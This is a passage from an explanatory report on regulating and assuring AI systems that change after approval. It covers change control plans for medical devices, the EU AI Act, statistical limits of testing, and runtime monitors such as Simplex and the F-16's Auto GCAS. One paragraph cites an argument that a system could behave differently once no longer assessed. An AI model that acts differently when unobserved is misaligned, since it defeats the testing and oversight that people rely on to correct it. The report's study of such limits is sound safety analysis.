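Updates would be less worrying if hospitals and regulators could quickly tell when one had gone wrong. George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues examined the public evidence for 903 AI devices. As RAPS (2025) reported, they concluded that it was hard to predict from this evidence how the devices would perform over time and in wider use.

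Recalls provide some information about what happens to devices after authorization. The research letter *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 950 devices that FDA had authorized by November 2024. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of them had been involved in 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

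These numbers matter for plans mainly because, under a PCCP, makers compare each new version with the one FDA authorized. If premarket testing missed an error in the authorized version, an update can match that version's performance and keep the error. Early recalls are also a reason to let makers release improvements quickly, as long as someone detects the problem and the plan covers the fix. The numbers don't show that updates caused the recalls, and few of the devices could have had a plan.

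More monitoring would help, but it costs hospitals and makers money. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes extra surveillance only for AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, leaving the rest to existing safety processes. This seems a sensible way to set priorities, but a regulator would have to reassess devices as they changed. An update can make a predictable device less predictable, especially if it adds new inputs, as Fibresolve's did.

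### The EU's rule on changes fixed in advance

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule, but it is much shorter than FDA's guidance. Before a company can sell an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Many AI medical devices are in this class, and for them the check involves an independent assessor called a notified body.

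Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". But for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale or into service, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered the change.

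It is less clear whether the exception helps a product like Fibresolve. The recital describes systems that learn by "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas IMVARIA's staff built and tested version 2 themselves. On a literal reading, the explicit exception covers software that changes itself but not software that engineers retrain, which would be odd because retrained software is easier to check. The general definition in Article 3(23) probably solves this problem, because it limits substantial modifications to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and does not mention learning.

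Khan and Saeed point out that the Act also doesn't say how precisely a provider must describe a future change, as do Carvalho and colleagues. The documentation has to explain how the system will continue to comply, but Article 43(4) has no equivalent of FDA's list of tests and acceptance criteria for each change. "Periodic retraining on new hospital data" might satisfy one notified body but not another. Under Article 96, the Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification.

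Until there are standards on this, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as substantial if it changes clinically relevant performance that the provider has documented. This cautious reading would leave little room for planned changes, since companies usually retrain a model to change its performance. Under it, Fibresolve's 3.6-point gain in sensitivity could require a new assessment.

None of this has been tested in practice yet, because the EU has postponed the requirements that a conformity assessment checks. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as prioritizing emergency calls (Council of the EU, 2026). They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in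 Annex I, such as those on medical devices. According to the amendment, the delay occurred because standards were late and some member states were slow to set up their authorities.

Medical devices also have to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. According to Khan and Saeed, that regulation has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's concept of substantial modification, so a change that the AI Act permits in advance could still need a notified body's attention under device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to close this gap. Under the proposal, as described in RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, a manufacturer could agree a predetermined change control plan with its notified body and then make the listed changes without notifying the body first.

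The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. That could matter more for medical devices than the wording of Article 43(4). Annex I has two sections, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under the laws in Section B. The Omnibus has already moved the EU's machinery law there. If legislators moved the device regulation there too, Article 43(4) would no longer apply to medical devices, and their makers would depend on the proposed plans instead.

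### Common principles and national differences

IMDRF published its document in August 2026 to bring national approaches closer together. It uses the same three-part plan as FDA and also keeps every change within the device's original intended use. It covers all medical software, with or without AI, but no other devices. It isn't binding, and some IMDRF members may not accept plans at all.

The IMDRF document is more specific than the EU's rule on some points. It calls for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. Fibresolve's margin was quantitative and IMVARIA fixed it in advance, but a margin taken from a confidence bound is not obviously clinically meaningful. IMDRF also wants makers to keep monitoring the combined effect of their changes and to confirm that the evidence still supports the device's intended use and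 risk profile.

Each country still decides other points, such as whether a maker may revise a plan slightly without a new authorization and whether updates may differ between hospitals. Countries also disagree about which changes need approval, and therefore about which changes a plan has to list.

The UK and Canadian regulators have worked with FDA on pre-approved changes since 2023, when the three agreed on five guiding principles. The UK regulator, MHRA, published these as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under the principles, changes should be specific, based on risk and consistent with the device's original purpose, but each country sets its own legal procedure. Australia's regulator has issued its own draft guidance, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

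These differences are especially difficult for countries that rely on another regulator's approval instead of doing a full review themselves. Suppose such a country accepts a device because FDA authorized it, but has no law on change plans. When the maker updates the device under its US plan, FDA makes no new decision for that country to rely on. The maker would have to seek that country's approval for the new version or keep supplying the old one there.

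## What testing can show about versions and behaviour not yet seen

A change plan sets the test for an update before the update exists, so it protects patients only as well as that test does. Small losses can also add up over several updates, because each test covers only one. Suppose the maker of the patient monitor compares each new version only with the one before it, again with a 3-point margin. Five passing updates could then lower sensitivity from 90% to 75%. If the maker compares every version with the original, the minimum passing sensitivity stays at 87% however many updates there are.

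### Small losses that add up

A version exactly 3 points worse would pass only about one time in 20, so five such passes in a row are very unlikely. Versions with smaller losses pass more often, especially in large tests. With 10,000 episodes, a version 2 points worse than the 90% original would pass about nine times in ten. In drug research, where a new drug may need to be only nearly as good as the last one, statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

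Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for bio-creep in simulated updates to medical software. They compared six policies for approving updates automatically. Four tested each update, which had to be better on sensitivity or specificity and at most 5 points worse on the other. Of the remaining two, one approved every update and the other approved none.

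In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points, even though each update looks like a reasonable trade. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.

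| Policy | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline: compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset: compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC: compare with all approved versions and limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR: like BAC, but the limit loosens after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |
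| Blind: approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |

Comparing each update with the previous version let sensitivity fall by about 7 points over roughly nine approved updates. Comparing with the original version prevented this, but it worked badly in the second simulation, where the original was poor, because once the software had improved to about 80%, a much worse version could still beat the original. A fixed reference therefore sets a minimum standard but doesn't protect later gains.

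FDA asks makers for both comparisons, which helps, but a monitor that had improved to 94% could still slip to 91% and then to 88%, since each step is within 3 points of the last and above 87%. BAC would block the second step because it compares a new version with every earlier one. It also accounts for the number of tests. Each test uses up part of an error allowance, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds to 0.2 or less. That part becomes available again once the test has left the window.

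The drawback is that good updates take longer to approve. When every proposed model was 4 points better than the current one, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation under BAC and 77.1% under Reset, though both ended at about 80%. Feng and colleagues concluded that no such policy could control errors indefinitely without slowing good updates much more. They suggested that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between, so a change plan that followed this suggestion would need an expiry date.

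### Using one test set many times

These policies tested updates on newly collected patient data. Patients with reliable diagnoses are expensive to find, so makers have a reason to reuse earlier ones, as IMVARIA did for Fibresolve. Reusing them once may do little harm. But suppose a company trains 20 versions of the patient monitor, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, tests them on the same 1,000 episodes and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores vary independently, that version will score about 91.8% on average, though it is no better than the others.

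The inflation gets worse if developers use each result to decide what to try next, because the model then adapts to chance features of those particular patients. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022; four of the six researchers worked at FDA) simulated such a developer. The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and continued in the direction of any that did.

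Each test had a 10% risk of passing a worse model. In 75% of runs, at least one worse model passed. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Sequential testing deals with this by sharing one error allowance among all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowance equally, but it has to cover every test that could arise. A developer's choice of each new model can depend on which earlier ones passed, so 15 updates allow for 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% risk among them leaves about three in a million for each, and few good updates could pass a test that strict.

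Feng and colleagues recover some of this lost power. When an update passes, their methods transfer its share of the allowance to later tests. They also account for the tendency of successive versions to make the same mistakes. In the simulation with the 50 harmful changes, all the corrected methods kept the risk of approving any worse model to 10%. In a second simulation, most updates were improvements, and the developer could test up to 15 of them on 800 cases. The plain Bonferroni correction approved an average of two updates, while the best new method approved 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on real intensive-care records with a model that predicted dangerously low blood pressure.

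The best method requires developers to specify in advance how they would update the model if they ignored the test results, which would fit easily into a modification protocol. It also requires that developers learn only whether an update passed. This is harder to meet because under a PCCP the developers run the tests and can see the full results. The guarantee would hold only if a separate group kept the test data and reported only pass or fail.

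### Failures too rare to see

A test on 1,000 episodes can measure a sensitivity of about 90% fairly well, but it reveals almost nothing about a failure that happens once in a million uses. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since a system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record even less often:

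(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. A bound of one in a million needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour, and a bound that low takes about 4.6 billion failure-free trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula for the error in an average, gives a very different number. If t is the largest error allowed and α is the risk of exceeding it, the number of trials is:

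n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, this comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials, or 500 million times as many. At 1,000 trials a second, the first test would take 53 days and the second about 73 million years. Hoeffding's inequality is valid for rare failures but requires far more trials than necessary. It holds for any independent results within a known range, so it doesn't take into account how little the results of a very reliable system vary.

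Even the smaller number of trials is impractical to run in the real world. If each trial is an hour of driving, 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for about 525 years. Reliability researchers call such targets "ultra-high reliability", and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeats their conclusion that failure-free operation alone can't feasibly show that a system meets them.

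*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends combining the trials with other evidence through conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the prior beliefs they can justify, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In an example from Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), an assessor is 90% sure before any trials that the failure probability is no higher than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. By their formula, about 840 million failure-free trials would then give 95% confidence that it is no higher than 10⁻⁹, compared with 3 billion under the rule of three. But the assessor needs good grounds for being 90% sure of such a low probability, and those would have to come mostly from something other than testing.

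*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the trials must all be on the same version of the software. Each change under a plan would therefore, in principle, restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite work on carrying evidence over from the old version, but it relies on assumptions that someone has to justify separately, such as that the change was an improvement.

They also show that records of past failures can mislead if they lack detail. A safety monitor in a car can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who accounts for the type of mistake would need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. A calculation that ignores the type gives about a thousandth of that number. This calculation leaves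 out the possibility that one kind of failure is much more common than the assessor thought, so it is less cautious than it looks, even though it assumes the worst about everything it includes.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for neural networks based on this kind of statistical bound. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of disturbances ε that the system must tolerate. The developer uses sampling to show that the failure rate within that range is no higher than δ. The test uses only the network's outputs, so an outside body could run it without access to the model's weights and repeat it after every update.

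The sampling uses two existing tools. The first, RoMA, takes an input that the network classifies correctly, such as an image of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with small random changes. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy, checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and rescales them if they don't. It then uses the distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a sample of images from one category, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error.

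The certificate therefore covers small random changes to familiar kinds of input. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar scenes, as Levy and Perl make clear. It also doesn't measure ordinary accuracy, because gRoMA skips any image that the network misclassifies before any change is made. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested the tool on a network that sorts small images into ten categories. The network misclassified 6.3% of its test images, but its robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%.

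That experiment used 100 images per category and allowed an error of 5 percentage points, 50 million times larger than 10⁻⁹. With 100 images, the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of overstating a score by that much to 61%. Levy and colleagues reported a chance below 0.16% for every category by assuming that each image's score lies within five standard deviations of the average, instead of anywhere between 0 and 100%.

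RoMA's accuracy has better support, though only for common failures. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared it with an exact count on six small networks, and its estimates were within 1 percentage point. But those networks failed on 10.6% to 95% of the inputs in the test region. An error of 1 point hardly matters at those rates, but it is 10 million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The exact count did not finish within 24 hours on five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

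Estimates of very low failure rates also depend heavily on the shape of the bell curve far from the average. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of 1,000 altered inputs usually reaches only a little past three. The sample can therefore fit the curve well without showing whether the curve is accurate at six.

Levy and colleagues also tested two language models that classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed, even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 points of an exhaustive count, but without the normal distribution they have no formal guarantee.

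Levy and Perl illustrate the whole procedure with an automatic braking system. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The example includes no measurements, and they leave validation on a real system to future work. If every misread image counted as a failure, a system processing ten images a second could misread only one in 36 trillion. No experiment with these tools comes close to demonstrating a rate that low. The first stage of the proposal may be more useful for now, since it would make regulators state publicly what failure rate they accept before anyone sees the results.

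### What the calculations assume

The rule of three and Hoeffding's inequality both assume that trials are independent. Images from one drive share weather, roads and lens condition, so a car that records a million images over 1,000 drives has not supplied a million independent trials. If failures depend mainly on such conditions, a record with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 1,000 drives, not 3 in a million images.

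Salako and Muhammad calculated how much confidence an assessor can justify when there is some doubt that the trials are independent. As the number of failure-free trials grew, that confidence first rose and then fell toward zero. A very long run without failures can also come from an unsafe system whose failures occur in clusters, if the car has driven only in easy conditions. On this reasoning, testing in new conditions is more useful than extending the same run.

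Conditions must also stay much the same after the test for its results to hold. In the bio-creep study, Feng and colleagues simulated changes that made different models better at different times. The cautious BAC policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model, left alone, would have reached 77%. The policy had approved models that looked better only because of when they were tested. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error guarantees require data from the same distribution throughout, and looks for approval methods that can cope with shifts.

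The last assumption is that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is assessing it. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that passing an assessment does not by itself limit what a system does afterwards. If behaviour can change after the assessment, more trials beforehand will only measure the earlier behaviour more precisely.

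### Watching for drift after release

Monitoring after release can reveal some of the changes that testers could not anticipate. Suppose staff review 200 episodes of instability each month and count how many the patient monitor detected. If its true sensitivity is still 90%, the monthly score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. A common type of control chart sets its lower limit three standard deviations below the expected score. Here that limit is 83.6%, so staff would investigate after any month with 167 or fewer detections.

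| True sensitivity | Chance of crossing the limit in a month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no drift) | 0.3% | Nearly 30 years |
| 87% | 9% | 11 months |
| 85% | 30% | 3 months |
| 80% | 91% | 1 month |

The chart would detect a large drop quickly and almost never raise a false alarm. But it would take 11 months on average to detect a fall to 87%, the lowest level the margin allows. To shorten this delay, staff could set the limit closer to 90% and accept more false alarms, or use a cumulative chart, which adds up the shortfalls from successive months and so detects small, lasting declines sooner.

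Any such chart needs someone to find the episodes the software missed, because the software's alarm log doesn't contain them. For some products, the correct result isn't known until much later. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer was checking it against diagnoses made over the following 30 months, so a decline in performance could go unnoticed for more than two years. Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence of whether it was correct. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and no collision follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

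In the meantime, makers can monitor inputs such as patients' ages or the types of scanner in use, which they can check without waiting for a diagnosis. A shift in the inputs is a reason to look more closely, but it may be harmless. Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same, for example if doctors change how they define the condition.

Rare failures are the hardest to monitor. Suppose hospitals use a device 10,000 times a month and its rate of dangerous failures rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. At the new rate, the first failure would occur after ten months on average. Even at the old rate, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten months.

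## How runtime assurance bounds an untrusted component

Testing can't show that a complicated controller fails less than once in a billion flight hours, and a control chart may take months to reveal a decline. Runtime assurance avoids both problems by making safety depend on the monitor and the fallback instead of the controller. Engineers keep those two parts simple enough to verify thoroughly, so the controller can be a neural network, off-the-shelf software, or a person.

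### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues introduced the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the mid-1990s. Sha (2008) explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove this for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if it can only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorted the list by hand in its place.

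A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha argues that the system can safely carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller could still stabilize the aircraft afterwards.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. In another example, the untrusted component is a patient after surgery who presses a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to stay safe however often the patient presses the button.

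According to Sha, engineers still have to verify three properties of a Simplex system: faults in the untrusted component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. For example, the design would fail if a neural network could overwrite the monitor's limits in shared memory.

### The parts in ASTM F3269-21

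The standards organization ASTM International turned this idea into requirements for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, replaced a first edition from 2017 and may also suit some crewed aircraft. It has five parts:

| Part | ASTM's name | What it does | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted function | Complex Function | Proposes a command | No |
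| Input checks | Input Manager | Reject invalid or inconsistent data | Yes |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Compares behaviour with a threshold and selects a source of commands | Yes |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Passes on a command from exactly one source | Yes |
| Fallback | Recovery Function | Has a safe command ready at all times | Yes |

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, write that the verified parts need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed by itself. If a failure of the function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the strictest requirements. This approach saves effort because these parts are much simpler than a neural network.

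ASTM asks designers to define two boundaries. The outer one, the predefined bounds, marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it means the system has failed. The inner one is the threshold at which the monitor triggers the fallback. ASTM counts the fallback as successful if it brings the drone back inside the threshold and returns control to the untrusted function, or if it keeps the drone between the two boundaries indefinitely.

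Designers must also work out where this protection applies. ASTM defines coverage as the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of conditions that one fallback can handle, and each D_M is the same for one monitor. The drone may use the system only within D_RTA. Taken literally, the formula would include conditions where the only working monitor watches for fences and the only working fallback avoids the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues rule this out by requiring a monitor that can trigger a suitable fallback.

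### Safe states and recoverable states

Suppose a neural network steers a drone towards a fence it must not cross. The state x of the drone consists of its distance d from the fence and its speed v towards it. The safe set S contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment:

S = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}

For the fence, φ(x) is simply d. By this definition a drone one metre from the fence and flying at 15 m/s is safe, although nothing can now stop it from crossing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The monitor therefore has to work with a smaller set R of recoverable states:

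R = {x : the fallback, started at x, keeps the state in S from then on}

Let F(x, u) be the state that a command u would lead to from the current state x. The monitor allows u only if F(x, u) is in R, and otherwise switches to the fallback. It has to switch while the drone is still in R, because outside R the fallback might not prevent a crossing.

This rule keeps the drone safe at every step, however the network chooses u, provided the drone starts in R. If the monitor allows a command, the next state is in R because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor blocks the command, the fallback takes a step from a state in R, and the next state is also in R because it lies on a path that the fallback can follow safely to the end. Every step therefore ends in R, which lies inside S.

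Suppose the drone flies at 15 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and takes 0.2 seconds to react. The distance it needs is:

v²/(2b) + vτ = 15²/(2 × 5) + 15 × 0.2 = 22.5 + 3 = 25.5 m

A monitor that triggers braking 20 m from the fence acts too late. The drone travels 3 m before it starts to slow, which leaves 17 m, and it hits the fence at 7.4 m/s. Triggering at 20 m would be early enough only if the drone were flying at 13.2 m/s or less.

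Now suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the drone is 28 m from the fence. The input checks first compare the GPS position with a second sensor and pass on the distance and speed. The network proposes a command, while the fallback has "brake" ready. The monitor then calculates where the network's command would leave the drone:

| Command | Next distance | Next speed | Distance needed | Result |
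|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 26.5 m | 15 m/s | 25.5 m | Allowed |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 26.5 m | 15.5 m/s | 27.1 m | Blocked |

If the network commands the drone to hold its speed, the switch passes that command to the motors. In the next cycle, holding speed again would leave only 25.0 m to the fence, so the monitor selects the fallback. The drone starts braking at 26.5 m and stops a metre from the fence.

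### Marking the boundary

A monitor can't try out the fallback from every state in flight, so engineers look for a function that marks the edge of R. A barrier function h is zero or more in recoverable states and negative outside them. For the drone:

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b) − vτ

To trust h, engineers must prove that it can't fall below zero while the fallback is in control. Once the brakes take hold, the reaction term no longer applies. The distance d and the term v²/(2b) then both shrink at rate v, so their difference stays constant. When the drone stops, v is zero and this difference is the distance left. Yang, Islam and colleagues use proofs of this kind, called barrier certificates, to find the recoverable region for Simplex systems.

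A Lyapunov function gives a stronger guarantee. It works like a measure of energy, which is zero at the target state and falls everywhere else while the fallback is in control. Hobbs and colleagues give an example for a weight on a damped spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, which must both stay between −1 and 1. Under the fallback, the velocity changes at rate −x₁ − x₂. Their function is:

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

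Differentiating V gives dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive. A weight that starts with V ≤ 1 therefore keeps V ≤ 1, and every such state is within the limits. The region V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, but the monitor would block them unnecessarily because V doesn't prove that they are recoverable.

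For an aircraft with many variables, finding such a function may be too hard. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback a few seconds ahead and check that the path stays within the limits and ends in a manoeuvre known to be safe, such as a level circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

All these methods rely on a model of the machine. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 31.1 m to stop instead of 25.5 m. If its position could also be wrong by 2 m, the monitor has to act at 33.1 m. ASTM requires designers to also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) says that existing methods for designing fallbacks don't consider a deadline for correcting an unsafe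 course.

### Why the untrusted part may change

The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it stays valid when the network changes. The drone's maker could retrain the network every week, or let it learn in flight, and the monitor would still block any command that led outside R. Under a PCCP, by contrast, each new version has to pass a test before release. ASTM lists quick redesign of the untrusted function, even after certification, as one of the method's benefits. It wrote the 2021 edition partly so that such upgrades would need few changes to the approval.

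In practice the independence is incomplete, because monitors and fallbacks sometimes fail. Suppose they fail in one of every 10,000 cases where the drone needs them. If the network causes such a case once in 1,000 hours, the drone has an accident about once in 10 million hours. If an update makes the network cause one every 10 hours, accidents become 100 times as frequent, even though the monitor and fallback haven't changed. A limit on how often the fallback takes over would therefore be a sensible condition for releasing an update. ASTM also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor function, and Hobbs and colleagues say designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

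An update can also make the monitor's model of the drone inaccurate. If the new network lets the drone carry a heavier load, it may brake at less than 5 m/s², and the old boundary would be wrong.

### Adaptive control for damaged aircraft

Supporters of adaptive flight control often want it for aircraft that have lost part of a wing or tail. John Rushby, who argued for moving some certification to runtime, considers using Simplex for this purpose in the slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. The adaptive controller would fly the aircraft inside a protected region defined by a certified conventional controller. But damage changes how the aircraft responds to its controls, and the certified controller may no longer be able to recover it. The region's boundary is therefore least reliable after the kind of damage that adaptation is meant to handle.

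Rushby's alternative is to remove the boundary when the aircraft is damaged and let the adaptive controller do what it can. This requires a way to decide that the aircraft is damaged, but Rushby thinks that an automatic switch would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. He also thinks it is almost impossible to state useful assumptions about the damage, since any part of any surface might be missing, or still attached and flapping. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha likewise accept that a physical failure can make the original Simplex design unsuitable, and they propose a more robust version for combined software and physical failures.

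Flight tests give the concern some support. From 2006 to 2008, NASA compared flights with and without an adaptive neural network under simulated damage and control faults. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the project revealed unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009 NASA began a project to make adaptive controllers easier to verify.

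Rushby is more positive about using adaptation to save fuel or simplify a design. An aircraft may need up to 30 sets of control parameters for different speeds, heights and weights, and engineers have to certify each set. With Simplex, they could certify a few crude controllers that only have to be safe, and let an adaptive controller improve performance within their limits. In these cases the aircraft is undamaged, so the model used to set the boundary still applies.

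### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The best-known runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery from a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity. If that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

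Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* credits it with saving three F-22s as well. Whether a pilot would have crashed without the system is always a judgement, but it is an easy one when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science reported two such cases over Nevada, in which the pilots regained consciousness only during the system's pull-up.

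The total doesn't include unnecessary recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't establish a success rate. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes.

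Auto GCAS also had to avoid annoying pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This gives the monitor a narrow window, because an earlier recovery would irritate an alert pilot and a later one would not prevent a crash. At 400 knots, the aircraft covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds.

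### Tests with a neural network and on a newer jet

Fighter pilots rarely need rescuing, so the F-16's record doesn't show how well a monitor would handle a bad neural network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reports a more direct test at the aerospace company Collins. A network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline, and that estimate guided the steering. Engineers deliberately trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

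Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position independently, using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system used whichever estimate had the highest confidence. If it predicted that the aircraft would stray too far, it ordered the aircraft to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe with both badly trained networks. However, Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or a failure rate. An aircraft on a taxiway also has an unusually good fallback because it can stop.

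Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a barrier-function system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. An AI can fly this aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot supplied the untrusted commands and deliberately tried to break the limits. Instead of switching suddenly, the system blended the pilot's command with the fallback's:

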